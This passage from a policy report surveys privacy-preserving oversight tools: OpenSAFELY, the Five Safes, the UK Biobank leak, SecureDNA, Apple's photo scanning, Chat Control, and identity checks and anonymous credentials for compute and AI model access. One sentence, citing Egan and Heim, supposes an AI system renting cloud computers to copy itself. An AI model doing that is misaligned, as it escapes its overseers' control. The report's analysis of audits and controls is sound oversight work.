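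4. The platform runs the code on the real records, where they already lie. A public website logs what ran, who requested it and when.
5. She views the resulting tables and graphs in a secure area and asks to release the ones she needs.
6. At least two trained checkers examine each file, and both must approve it. Most requests take less than a week.
7. The code becomes public along with the results. If she abandons the project, it becomes public within 12 months of its first run on real records.

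The dummy data also lets OpenSAFELY publish all of the researchers' code, because code written without seeing a real record cannot reveal private information about patients. Anyone can then check whether a researcher kept to the approved purpose, whereas most facilities publish only a list of projects. But readers of the log must trust the operators to record every run, and the two companies still hold the patient records in readable form.

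The first major OpenSAFELY study, in 2020, analysed 17 million patient records to find out who was most likely to die of COVID-19. It found that existing health conditions alone could not explain the higher death rates among Black and South Asian people. The University of Oxford credits the study with shaping government advice on who should shield at home. Researchers later used OpenSAFELY to track vaccination across nearly 58 million records, and by 2026 they had published more than 100 papers with it.

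New projects may reach far fewer patients. As of January 2026, researchers could not use Optum's records because Optum and NHS England had not agreed on funding. *OpenSAFELY Re-development* (2025), a notice on the UK government's procurement site, Find Tender, lists a one-year contract worth £1.9 million before tax to restore a research environment at Optum. However, a pilot that runs until March 2027 opened OpenSAFELY to research on any health question. By January 2026, more than 80 percent of GP practices had agreed to take part, according to OpenSAFELY (2026).

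NHS England charges each project £25,000 a year before tax to use OpenSAFELY. NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY analytics platform* breaks this into £1,431 for the application, £15,000 for use of the system and £8,569 for preparing data and administration. The price is provisional because NHS England is still working out what the service costs to run. The charity Wellcome is also contributing £17 million over seven years, so the fee is probably less than the full cost.

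### A framework without a measure

The Five Safes framework does not define how safe is safe enough. In *Not fit for Purpose*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) object that an organisation can adopt the framework and declare its data safe even when anyone could re-identify the people in it. The framework does not favour strong methods such as differential privacy over weak ones. It also provides for only a single assessment of risk, although data that seems anonymous today may become identifiable when someone publishes another dataset.

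Culnane and colleagues also reject the idea that strength in one control makes up for weakness in another. Supporters of the Five Safes compare the five controls to the sliders on a graphic equaliser. Culnane and colleagues compare them to a house of cards, because an untrustworthy researcher can undo most of the other controls, for example by recording her screen while working through a remote connection.

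Green and Ritchie call part of this criticism a straw man, since the framework never treated "safe" as an absolute. They regard the lack of a metric as "an essential strength". Any risk calculation depends on guesses about an attacker's knowledge, motives and time, and people tend to trust a number more than they should. This argument is good against older methods of scoring anonymised data, but weaker against differential privacy, which needs no such guesses.

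Differential privacy cannot remove the need for the Five Safes, contrary to what Culnane and colleagues claim. As Bailie and Gong point out, it covers only some aspects of data and outputs. It cannot establish whether a project is ethical or who should have access.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to about whether the five dimensions are independent. Desai and colleagues call them independent mainly so that a committee can decide whether a project is ethical before discussing computer systems. Green and Ritchie accept that the risks depend on one another.

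The lack of a standard is a bigger problem for outsiders than for the people running a facility, because a patient or regulator has no way to test a claim of compliance. Green and Ritchie mention a British government body that calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they consider meaningless.

### The UK Biobank listings

In April 2026, data from UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic and health information on 500,000 volunteers, appeared for sale on the Chinese e-commerce platform Alibaba. At least one of the three listings seemed to cover every volunteer. The data included gender, month and year of birth, and lifestyle details, but not names. Alibaba removed the listings, and the British government said nobody had bought the data.

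The data was obtained without hacking. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament that it came from "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation", according to Financial Express' *Medical data of half a million British volunteers put up for sale*. Until late 2024, approved researchers could copy Biobank data to their own computers, and security experts had warned about this for years. The charity traced the listings to three institutions and withdrew their access. In Five Safes terms, Biobank released data nearly as detailed as a controlled facility would hold, but with the weak settings of a licensed download. The data's safety therefore depended on vetting people and projects, and the vetting failed.

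Biobank took its research platform offline and planned to limit the size of files researchers could export. The Whistler's *UK Biobank Breach Exposes 500,000 Records On Alibaba* reported that automated checks on exports would not be fully working until late 2026. In November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that Biobank would reopen in phases, with closer vetting of researchers and institutions, active monitoring and tougher penalties. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight must continue after a researcher gains access. Continued oversight would help with future copies of the data, but it cannot recall copies researchers already have.

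The case supports using controlled facilities, although they can leak too. Culnane and colleagues cite their earlier finding that an analyst working with an ONS system for linking records could target an individual using only what she could remember.

### Technology companies

The European Union has applied a similar model to social media. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children, or the measures companies take to reduce those risks. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

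A national regulator in the country where the company is based vets each application. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, publish her results free of charge and show that she can protect the data. The regulator can require her to work in a secure environment. The company has 15 days to ask for changes if it lacks the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. This improves on the self-assessment in the Five Safes, because the company cannot reject a project just because it is unwelcome. But the company still supplies the data, and the researcher may be unable to tell whether it is complete.

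New Zealand and France founded the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and technology companies, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. In one of its projects, LinkedIn and Dailymotion voluntarily let outside researchers use OpenMined's PySyft software to study their recommender systems, which choose what users see next. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* presents the project as a case study. Each company had to approve the researchers' questions, so the project demonstrated a way to give researchers access more than it gave them power to investigate.

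Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to training records. This access would be easier to provide in a controlled facility than in an enclave, because an auditor following up on something odd needs to browse and ask new questions. She could do this at a secure workstation, under the same kind of accreditation, logging and output checks that statisticians use.

### Model weights in a controlled facility

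Model weights are in one respect easier to protect than medical records, because they are so large. A patient's diagnosis fits in a sentence, but the weights of a model with a trillion parameters fill about a terabyte at one byte each. If a facility allowed one megabyte of exports a day, exporting all the weights would take about 2,700 years. An export cap would do little to protect the developer's other secrets, though. A training method may fit on a page, and a rival who obtained enough of the model's answers could use them to train an imitation.

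AI audits could also use an equivalent of dummy data, with an auditor writing her tests against a small public model and then submitting them to run on the real one. OpenSAFELY's public log would need more adjustment, because publishing the code of a safety test would reveal its questions. The facility could instead publish a commitment to each test as it runs and release the test once the auditor has retired it.

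"Safe data" has no close equivalent in AI audits. A statistical office can remove names or merge age groups and still have useful records, but blurring a model's weights produces a different model. The rules for outputs do not transfer well either, because they are designed for studies of populations, while an audit concerns one company and often one event. If a model gives usable instructions for a nerve agent once in 10,000 tests, a rule against reporting small counts would suppress the very result the audit needs to report.

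The largest difference from an AI audit is that the Five Safes assume the organisation holding the records is honest. They protect the records from researchers, whereas an audit investigates the organisation itself. Desai and colleagues raise a mild form of this problem when they ask what a data owner should do if a project's results are critical of it. An AI developer that approved the projects, ran the computers and checked the outputs could stop an embarrassing study at any of those stages. Article 40 takes the approval of projects away from the company. An AI audit would also need an independent output checker who could withhold trade secrets but not results that reflect badly on the developer. It would also need some proof that the model in the facility is the one the developer actually uses.

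## DNA orders and phone photos checked against a secret list

A screening system checks only whether the material it is given appears on a list, whereas researchers in a controlled facility can ask many questions of the same records. If both the material and the list are secret, neither side can show the other what it has. SecureDNA, a free service that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, handles this problem for companies that make DNA to order. In 2021, Apple announced a plan to use closely related cryptography to find known images of child sexual abuse among its customers' photos. Apple cancelled its plan in 2022, while governments have been moving towards compulsory DNA screening.

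### How SecureDNA checks an order

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA sends a manufacturer the sequence of bases, written as the letters A, C, G and T. Someone could order parts of a dangerous virus the same way, so the manufacturer needs to check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. However, the order may be a trade secret, and publishing the list could draw attention to new threats and help an attacker design sequences that evade it.

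*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how SecureDNA hides both the order and the list of hazards. The manufacturer's software cuts the order into every overlapping window of 30 bases, so an order of 1,000 bases produces 971 windows. It also makes some longer windows and translates the DNA into pieces of protein. SecureDNA cuts the hazards into windows of the same lengths and adds likely mutants, so the software only has to look for exact matches.

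Ordinary hashes would not hide the windows, because anyone could hash the genomes of all known viruses and compare the results. SecureDNA therefore uses a secret key, held on separate key servers. A small example, in which every result is the remainder after dividing by 23, shows how the lookup works:

1. The manufacturer's software turns a window into a number, say 3. It picks a random number, 4, and sends the key server 3^4, which is 12.
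2. The key server's secret is 5. It returns 12^5, which is 18.
3. The software removes its random number by calculating 18^3, which is 13. This works because 4 × 3 = 12, and in this arithmetic the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps, so raising a number to the 12th power leaves it unchanged. The result equals 3^5, the window's fingerprint under the secret key.
4. The software sends 13 to the database, which holds a fingerprint of the same kind for every hazard. If 13 is among them, the window matches.

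The key server receives only 12, which could have come from any window. The database receives only 13 and cannot trace it back without the key. The manufacturer learns whether there was a match, and the database's operator learns which entry matched.

A single key server could work out both the orders and the list, so SecureDNA splits the key. If one server held 2 and another held 3, they would return 12^2 = 6 and 12^3 = 3, and the software would multiply these to get 18. Neither server would know that the full key was 5. The real system uses Shamir's scheme, as the Danish auction did, so that, for example, any three of five servers can answer. The servers replace their shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three of them within the same period. They also limit how many windows each manufacturer can check, because otherwise someone could discover the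 list by submitting millions of guesses.

The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied". The result is only advisory for a company but binding for a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA inside a laboratory. A laboratory with a good reason to order hazardous DNA can get an exemption token. Its biosafety officer signs a list of the organisms the laboratory may work with, and the database ignores matches to those organisms. The researcher must also prove her identity, usually with a physical security key. The system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers of each exempted order, which makes a stolen token harder to use unnoticed.

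### Accuracy, security and adoption

Baum and colleagues screened more than 150,000 genes and shorter fragments, totaling 67 million base pairs, that manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. About 96 percent had no match, and SecureDNA would have denied 0.41 percent. They report no random false alarms, since every denied gene came from a listed hazard or a close relative. Some customers might disagree, because 18 percent of the genes with relevant matches came from relatives of listed viruses. Baum and colleagues argue that laboratories working with these viruses should already have permission. They also tested whether the system missed known hazards, but outsiders cannot easily repeat those tests because they used manufacturers' confidential data.

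The system checks a typical order in less time than most web pages take to load. Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of hardware for the key servers and the database could handle the world's DNA orders for five years.

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), an outside team, found a weakness in the software around the cryptography. Their paper, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, showed that the key servers and the database did not verify who was contacting them. An attacker who lured a manufacturer to a corrupted server could pose as that manufacturer and get around the query limit. SecureDNA fixed this in version 1.1.0. Its developers also told the team that keeping the list secret was not very important, because most known hazards are already public. Sherman and colleagues point out that a much simpler design would be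 enough if the list did not need protection.

Screening works only if manufacturers use it. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members of an industry consortium voluntarily use various methods to screen about 80 percent of global DNA synthesis. But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. Both can be true if a few large companies make most of the DNA, but an attacker needs only one provider that doesn't screen.

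The United States tightened its DNA screening rules on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two of its biosecurity specialists, explains the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more bases. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list and test the screening systems, which will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

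The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who helped design SecureDNA, also objects that a terrorist could order many fragments shorter than 50 bases from different suppliers and join them. SecureDNA's 30-base windows make this harder, but it is still possible with fragments shorter than 30 bases.

Bills in Congress would go further. One, described in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, would require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. Many in the industry want this because companies that screen now compete with others that avoid the cost. Gammack argues for mandatory screening on behalf of DNA providers in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*,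 notes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that American market rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

### Apple's plan for photos

Apple's plan covered photos that customers in the United States uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Other companies searched their customers' photos on their own servers, where they could view them. Apple wanted to do part of the comparison on the phone, an approach called client-side scanning, so that it would learn nothing about photos that did not match.

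An ordinary hash of a picture changes completely if one pixel changes. Apple's program NeuralHash gave a picture the same fingerprint even after someone resized it or slightly altered its colours. Apple would take fingerprints of known abuse images from child-protection organisations, disguise them with a secret key, and put the disguised list on every phone.

The comparison used private set intersection, a method for finding the items that two lists share without revealing the rest. Before uploading a photo, the phone would combine the photo's fingerprint with an entry from the disguised list to make a key, then use the key to encrypt a small copy of the photo and some other details. Apple could reconstruct the key only if the fingerprint matched the entry, and the phone could not determine whether they matched.

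A single match would still not let Apple see anything. The phone would lock the small copies a second time, with a key split into shares, and each match would release one share. Apple would need about 30 shares to open the copies. Phones would also send dummy matches, so Apple could not count the real ones below the threshold. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's staff would look at the copies. If they confirmed the matches, Apple would close the account and report the customer to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

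Apple claimed the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. In its tests, NeuralHash falsely matched 3 of 100 million ordinary photos, but Apple assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, when it set the threshold of 30 matches. Even at that rate, a customer with 100,000 photos would have 0.1 false matches on average. If the errors were independent, reaching 30 by accident would be far less likely than Apple claimed. But 30 shots of the same scene might all produce the same error, and someone could create false matches deliberately. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and made unrelated images with identical fingerprints. Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that a second fingerprint test on its servers would catch such images.

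### The objections and Apple's withdrawal

A more basic objection was that the same system could search for anything. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argued that client-side scanning creates serious risks for everyone, while its benefit to law enforcement is doubtful. A government could demand that a company add political images to the list, and customers could not tell. Criminals could study the software on their own phones and learn to evade it, and hackers could misuse it. The paper also rejected the claim that scanning on the device protects privacy, arguing that it extends the search to where people keep their most personal material.

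Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, is an author of both *Bugs in our Pockets* and the SecureDNA paper. His position is consistent, since *Bugs in our Pockets* is mainly about what scanning software does on people's own devices, while SecureDNA checks orders for a product that can be dangerous.

Apple replied that it would search only photos being uploaded to iCloud and refuse any government request to widen the list. The list would include only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-protection organisations under different governments, and Apple's staff would reject any match that was not an abuse image. Apple also promised to publish a hash of the disguised list so customers could confirm they all had the same one. An auditor could check that the list's entries came from the organisations Apple had named.

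These were useful safeguards against a single organisation adding an entry or Apple targeting a single customer. However, the hash is only a commitment to the list, so it does not show what the entries depict. The promise to refuse governments also depended on Apple's ability to keep it in every country where it sells phones.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, Apple's head of user privacy made largely the same argument as the plan's critics, that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to bulk surveillance.

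### The European dispute over messages

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a broader version of the same idea, a law known as Chat Control. It would let authorities order messaging services to search for child abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult prepares a child for abuse. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that the orders could cover end-to-end encrypted services, whose operators cannot read the messages. In practice, such a service would have to scan messages on its users' devices.

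The European Parliament's 2023 position excluded encrypted messages from scanning. In November 2025, the member states dropped compulsory scanning from their own position, though critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) said the new text still pressured companies to scan "voluntarily".

A temporary EU law that let companies voluntarily scan messages lapsed in April 2026, after Parliament refused by one vote to extend it. In July, the EU restored it until April 2028. bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that the restored version excludes encrypted messages and client-side scanning, and that a person must confirm each suspected case before a company reports it.

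Negotiators have not agreed on the permanent law. The main dispute, according to Meister (2026) in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, was that the member states wanted to let services choose whether to scan all users, while Parliament wanted to require scanning, but only of suspects. Talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. By late November, negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports. They still had to decide whether a judge must approve scanning and whether companies may search for grooming and previously unknown images. Their next round was due on 8 December.

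No list can contain unknown images, so a company would need software that judges each new picture or conversation, like the classifiers that screen AI prompts. Experts cited in The Brussels Times' *End of 'Chat Control'?* (2026) concluded that no available technology could detect abuse images without unacceptably high error rates.

### What the list may contain

Both SecureDNA and Apple's plan hide innocent material well. The differences that probably matter most to the public lie elsewhere.

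| | SecureDNA | Apple's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Whose material it checks | Customers ordering DNA from a participating manufacturer | Everyone in the United States who uploads photos to iCloud |
| Who controls the list | A curator and the SecureDNA Foundation | Child-protection organisations and Apple |
| What outsiders can check | Which public hazard an order matched | That all phones have the same list, and who supplied it |
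| What a match triggers | A warning or refusal, unless the customer has an exemption | After about 30 matches, staff review, a closed account and a report |

The cryptography does not limit what goes on the list. Once SecureDNA has disguised them, DNA fragments from smallpox and from a company's unpublished crop gene look equally random. Someone who controlled the list could add the crop gene and find out which manufacturer had received an order for it. Likewise, Apple's list could have contained a protest leaflet. In both cases, the mathematical guarantees would still hold, and all other orders and photos would stay as private as before.

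SecureDNA's main protection against this is that customers can see matches. When Baum and colleagues described the system, every entry on its list was a publicly known hazard, and a customer whose order was refused could see which entry had matched. A company that found its own crop gene on the list would complain. Apple's customers would not have learned of a match until Apple closed their accounts. Outsiders could not have inspected the original images either, because possessing them is generally a crime.

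This protection would weaken if SecureDNA added secret hazards, as its designers intend. They want scientists to be able to add a new threat without revealing it to anyone else, and write that "by design, no one" knows the whole list. This would prevent theft of the list, but it would also prevent anyone from reviewing it. Sherman and colleagues describe a more centralised arrangement, in which a curator fills the readable database and the foundation generates the key and issues the root certificates. The curator could at least answer for the entries, although customers would have to trust their judgement.

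The American policy puts a public agency in charge of the list, which gives Congress and the courts someone to question. But it also makes a bad entry more harmful, because a flagged order will go to the authorities as well as back to the manufacturer. A customer whose order is refused can ask why, but one reported to the FBI may not know there was a match.

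## Anonymous credentials and identity checks for compute and model access

The new American policy on DNA makes manufacturers check who their customers are as well as what they order. Governments and AI companies are applying the same idea to rented computing power and to models that could help someone break into computers. They currently do this by collecting passports and company ownership records. An anonymous credential could prove only the relevant fact, such as that a customer is an accredited security tester, without revealing who she is.

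### Identity checks on cloud customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that American cloud companies identify anyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. Banks call such checks know-your-customer, or KYC. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim thought renting was easier to control than exports, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. They also wanted governments to know who was building the most capable models. In a footnote, they added that requiring every customer to be a legal entity could stop an AI system from renting computers to copy itself.

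The checks would start at roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. A cloud company can work out a customer's total from the chip-hours it bills, without seeing any code or data. It would have to collect much more information about people, including the customer's directors and the birth date, home address and government ID number of anyone who controls the customer or owns at least a quarter of it. It would then report customers who fit a high-risk profile to the government.

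Banks' experience suggests that such rules need enforcement. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Some customers then began splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a broader rule. DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* explains that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify foreign customers and report any whose work could produce a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* objected that companies would have to demand documents from Americans too, to show they were not foreign. Companies would also have to keep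 foreign customers' payment details and the time and network address of every login. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) doubted that the checks would stop the most skilled attackers, since the Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon had used valid accounts.

AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025.

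The department has since taken a different route, with a rule on remote access to AI chips that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the department presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether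 the department has the legal authority for the rule, because it had supported a bill to grant it power over remote access and that bill has not become law.

### Identity checks on users of restricted models

AI companies use identity checks to decide who gets help with work they block for everyone else. Someone repairing a security flaw and someone exploiting it may ask a model the same question, so the company checks who is asking.

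OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals go through a government ID check run by the company Persona, and OpenAI also considers signals such as device health, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals also need a physical security key to sign in. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for organisations, says the requirements are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

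Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. The middle tier covers offensive testing and is open only to organisations, which must show evidence such as professional certifications and confirm that they run background checks. The highest tier covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

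To verify their identity with Anthropic, individuals have to present a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to use them for training or marketing. It does not accept mobile driving licences or other digital IDs, so an applicant could not use an anonymous credential stored on her phone.

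### How an anonymous credential works

Suppose a professional body issued credentials to security testers, and AI companies accepted them.

1. **Issue.** The tester's phone creates a secret key. The professional body checks her passport and qualifications once, then signs a list of attributes such as her birth date, her accreditation and an expiry date. The list also contains the secret key, in a disguised form that the professional body can sign but not read.
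2. **Showing.** The AI company asks whether she is accredited. Her phone keeps the credential and sends only a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid signature on a list that includes the accreditation.
3. **Unlinkability.** The phone uses fresh random numbers for each proof, so neither the company nor the professional body can match it to another proof or to the credential behind it. A payment card or network address can still give her away, so the rest of the service has to hide those too.
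4. **Revocation.** The professional body may need to cancel a credential. If every tester had to show a serial number, companies could recognise her by it. Her phone instead proves that its hidden serial number is not on the list of cancelled ones. A simpler method is to make credentials expire every week and refuse to renew them, though a dishonest tester could then keep working for up to a week.

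The cryptographer David Chaum proposed such a system in *Security without Identification* (1985). People would use a different pseudonym with each organisation and carry credentials from one to another without letting the organisations compare records. He had already invented blind signatures, which work like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The carbon copies the signature onto the document inside, which the signer never sees. A blind signature is best shown only once, because anyone who saw it twice would recognise it.

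In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published the first practical system that let someone show the same credential any number of times without anyone being able to link the showings. BBS signatures, which grew out of a 2004 scheme by Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, made credentials much smaller. In a draft internet standard, a BBS signature is 80 bytes however many attributes it covers.

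Privacy Pass (2018) went back to single-use tokens, which are simpler. Its designers wanted to help users of the anonymity network Tor, who constantly had to solve puzzles to prove they were human. A user solves one puzzle, receives a batch of tokens and spends one each time a website would otherwise show another puzzle. The original version disguised tokens with the same kind of arithmetic that SecureDNA uses to disguise DNA fragments. Apple's Private Cloud Compute also uses single-use credentials, based on blind signatures.

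### A weekly limit without names

Some services must check whether a customer has used up an allowance. OpenAI has enforced such a limit by checking customers' identities. heise online's *AI access only with verification* reports that a person could complete OpenAI's organisation verification only once in 90 days. An anonymous credential can enforce a similar limit without using the customer's name.

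Suppose a cloud company gives each person one block of computing time a week. The company's name and the week determine a public number B. The customer's phone raises B to the power of its secret key k and sends the result as a tag:

tag = B^k

It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that k is the key in a valid credential. The table shows the tags for two customers, Ana and Ben. Every result is the remainder after dividing by 23.

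| Service and week | B | Ana's tag (k = 5) | Ben's tag (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A, week 40 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Cloud A, week 41 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Cloud B, week 40 | 16 | 6 | 2 |

If Ana asks Cloud A for a second block in week 40, her phone can only produce 9 again, and Cloud A refuses. It does not learn her name, or that she is also the customer with tag 4 the following week. The two companies cannot match her 9 to her 6 either. With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible key, but a real system has around 2^255 keys, too many to try.

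To allow more than one block, the phone also feeds a counter into the calculation and proves that the counter is within the limit. A counter from 1 to 100, with blocks of 100 chip-hours, would cap each person at 10,000 chip-hours a week.

The cap would be of little use for the largest orders. Egan and Heim point out that customers who need thousands of connected chips usually negotiate with a sales team, and that the cloud company may already investigate whether they can pay. A customer who signs a $50 million contract will therefore not be anonymous. The cap could be more useful to small companies and university groups, which could prove that they stay below the threshold without disclosing anyone's home address.

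But a buyer could evade the cap by using several providers, because each provider's name goes into the calculation and Ana gets a full allowance at every one. Providers could prevent this by using the same B each week and sharing a list of used tags. The list would contain only random-looking numbers, so it would be less sensitive than the customer information that Egan and Heim expected rivals to exchange. They warned that antitrust law might restrict such exchanges and suggested private set intersection, the technique in Apple's photo plan. A buyer could still get an extra allowance from a provider abroad that refused to join.

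A buyer could also recruit other people with credentials. The 10,000-chip training run in the six-layer proposal would use 1.68 million chip-hours a week, so 168 people could cover it. The unlinkability that protects honest customers would also hide that these people were working for the same buyer. The cloud company might still notice 168 customers' machines exchanging data constantly, as chips must when they train a model together.

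Issuing one credential per company would not solve this, because a buyer can set up shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US rule requiring companies to disclose their real owners would make that harder, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025.

### Age checks in phone wallets

The largest trials of these ideas are age checks. Many governments issue driving licences and identity cards for phones, but they sign them with ECDSA, a standard method that was not designed for anonymous use. In 2024 Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google showed that a phone could prove that such a signature was valid without revealing it. Their method uses the sumcheck protocol and can take as little as 1.2 seconds on a phone. Google announced the feature for age checks in its Wallet app in 2025 and then published the code.

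The European Commission released a prototype age-verification app in July 2025, with Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain as the first pilot countries. It lets a website confirm that a visitor is over 18 without learning her birth date. The initial design gave each phone a batch of single-use certificates, with zero-knowledge proofs planned for later. Single-use certificates stop two websites from recognising the same visitor, but they do not protect her if a website and the issuer compare records, because the issuer has seen every certificate.

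The same weakness affects the larger EU Digital Identity Wallet, which a 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer by the end of 2026. In June 2024 a group of cryptographers, including Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, warned that the wallet's technical design did not provide the privacy the regulation called for. They recommended anonymous credentials such as BBS. One obstacle is that the security chips in most phones support ECDSA but not BBS. Google's approach avoids this obstacle by building the proof around ECDSA signatures.

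### Personhood credentials and their critics

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. The 32 authors included Andrew Trask of OpenMined and staff of OpenAI and Microsoft. They argued that AI systems would increasingly pass online tests for humans, but could not yet appear in person at an office or forge a digital signature.

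An issuer would give each person at most one personhood credential. Leaving the week out of the tag calculation would give the holder a stable pseudonym at each service. A website could then limit everyone to one account, or ban a spammer permanently, without learning any names. AI developers could use this to stop one customer from spreading a suspicious project across a hundred accounts. But criminals can get personhood credentials too, and any holder can let an AI system use theirs.

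Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2025 that one identity per person is risky even with zero-knowledge proofs. Many people now keep several accounts so that their employer or government cannot connect everything they say, and they would lose this protection if each service allowed only one account per person. A government could also force someone to reveal their secret key. In the example above, an official who learned that Ana's key was 5 could recalculate all her tags and use them to find her past activity in the services' records.

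The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a different objection in 2025. Zero-knowledge proofs limit what a website learns from a check, but any number of websites can still demand one. If proving one's age or humanity becomes easy, more sites may require it, and people without a suitable phone or official documents will lose access to more of the internet. This objection seems right, and better cryptography could worsen the problem by removing websites' main reason not to require checks.

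### Finding the person after misuse

A provider can block the tag of an anonymous customer who uses a model to attack a hospital, but the police cannot use that tag to find and arrest the customer unless the system allows tracing. Whether to allow tracing is probably the hardest choice in designing these systems.

A credential scheme can automatically reveal the identity of a customer who exceeds a limit. Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor used this idea in 1988 to stop people from spending the same electronic coin twice. Suppose Ana's identity number is 42. Her phone hides it in a line, such as 42 + 7x, with a new slope for each allowance. Whenever she uses an allowance, the provider picks a random x and the phone reveals the height of the line at that point. At x = 3 the height is 63. The provider can't work out her identity number from this, because lines starting from any identity number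 can pass through that point. If she tries to use the same allowance again and the provider picks x = 10, her phone must reveal 112. Two points determine a line, so the provider can now calculate that it starts at 42.

This works because using an allowance twice, unlike misusing a model, has an exact mathematical definition. There is no way to calculate whether someone wanted a piece of attack code to test her own company's network or to break into another's.

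Escrowed identity leaves that decision to people. Each time the customer shows the credential, their phone encrypts their identity so that only designated keyholders can read it, and proves that the encrypted identity matches the credential. The provider stores the encrypted identity but cannot read it. If the provider later finds misuse, it gives its evidence to the keyholders. The system can require, for example, three of five keyholders to agree, so that no single official can identify a customer. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya included optional tracing in their 2001 system.

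Critics of escrow argue that a way to unmask customers invites abuse, because a government can demand its use for other purposes or a thief can steal the keys. Several of the researchers who wrote *Bugs in our Pockets* made a similar argument in 2015 against giving police special access to encrypted messages. Tracing also works worst against the most skilled attackers. If they use a stolen credential, the keyholders will unmask its rightful owner. Identity checks have a similar weakness, since the valid accounts in ITIF's example would have passed one.

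The case for escrow depends on what it replaces. Anthropic can already look up a verified user's identity without anyone else's approval, so escrow would give security testers more privacy than they have now. For an age check on an ordinary website, escrow would create a way to trace millions of people who had done nothing wrong. The harm that could come from a visitor lying about their age does not seem to justify that.

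### Who gets a credential

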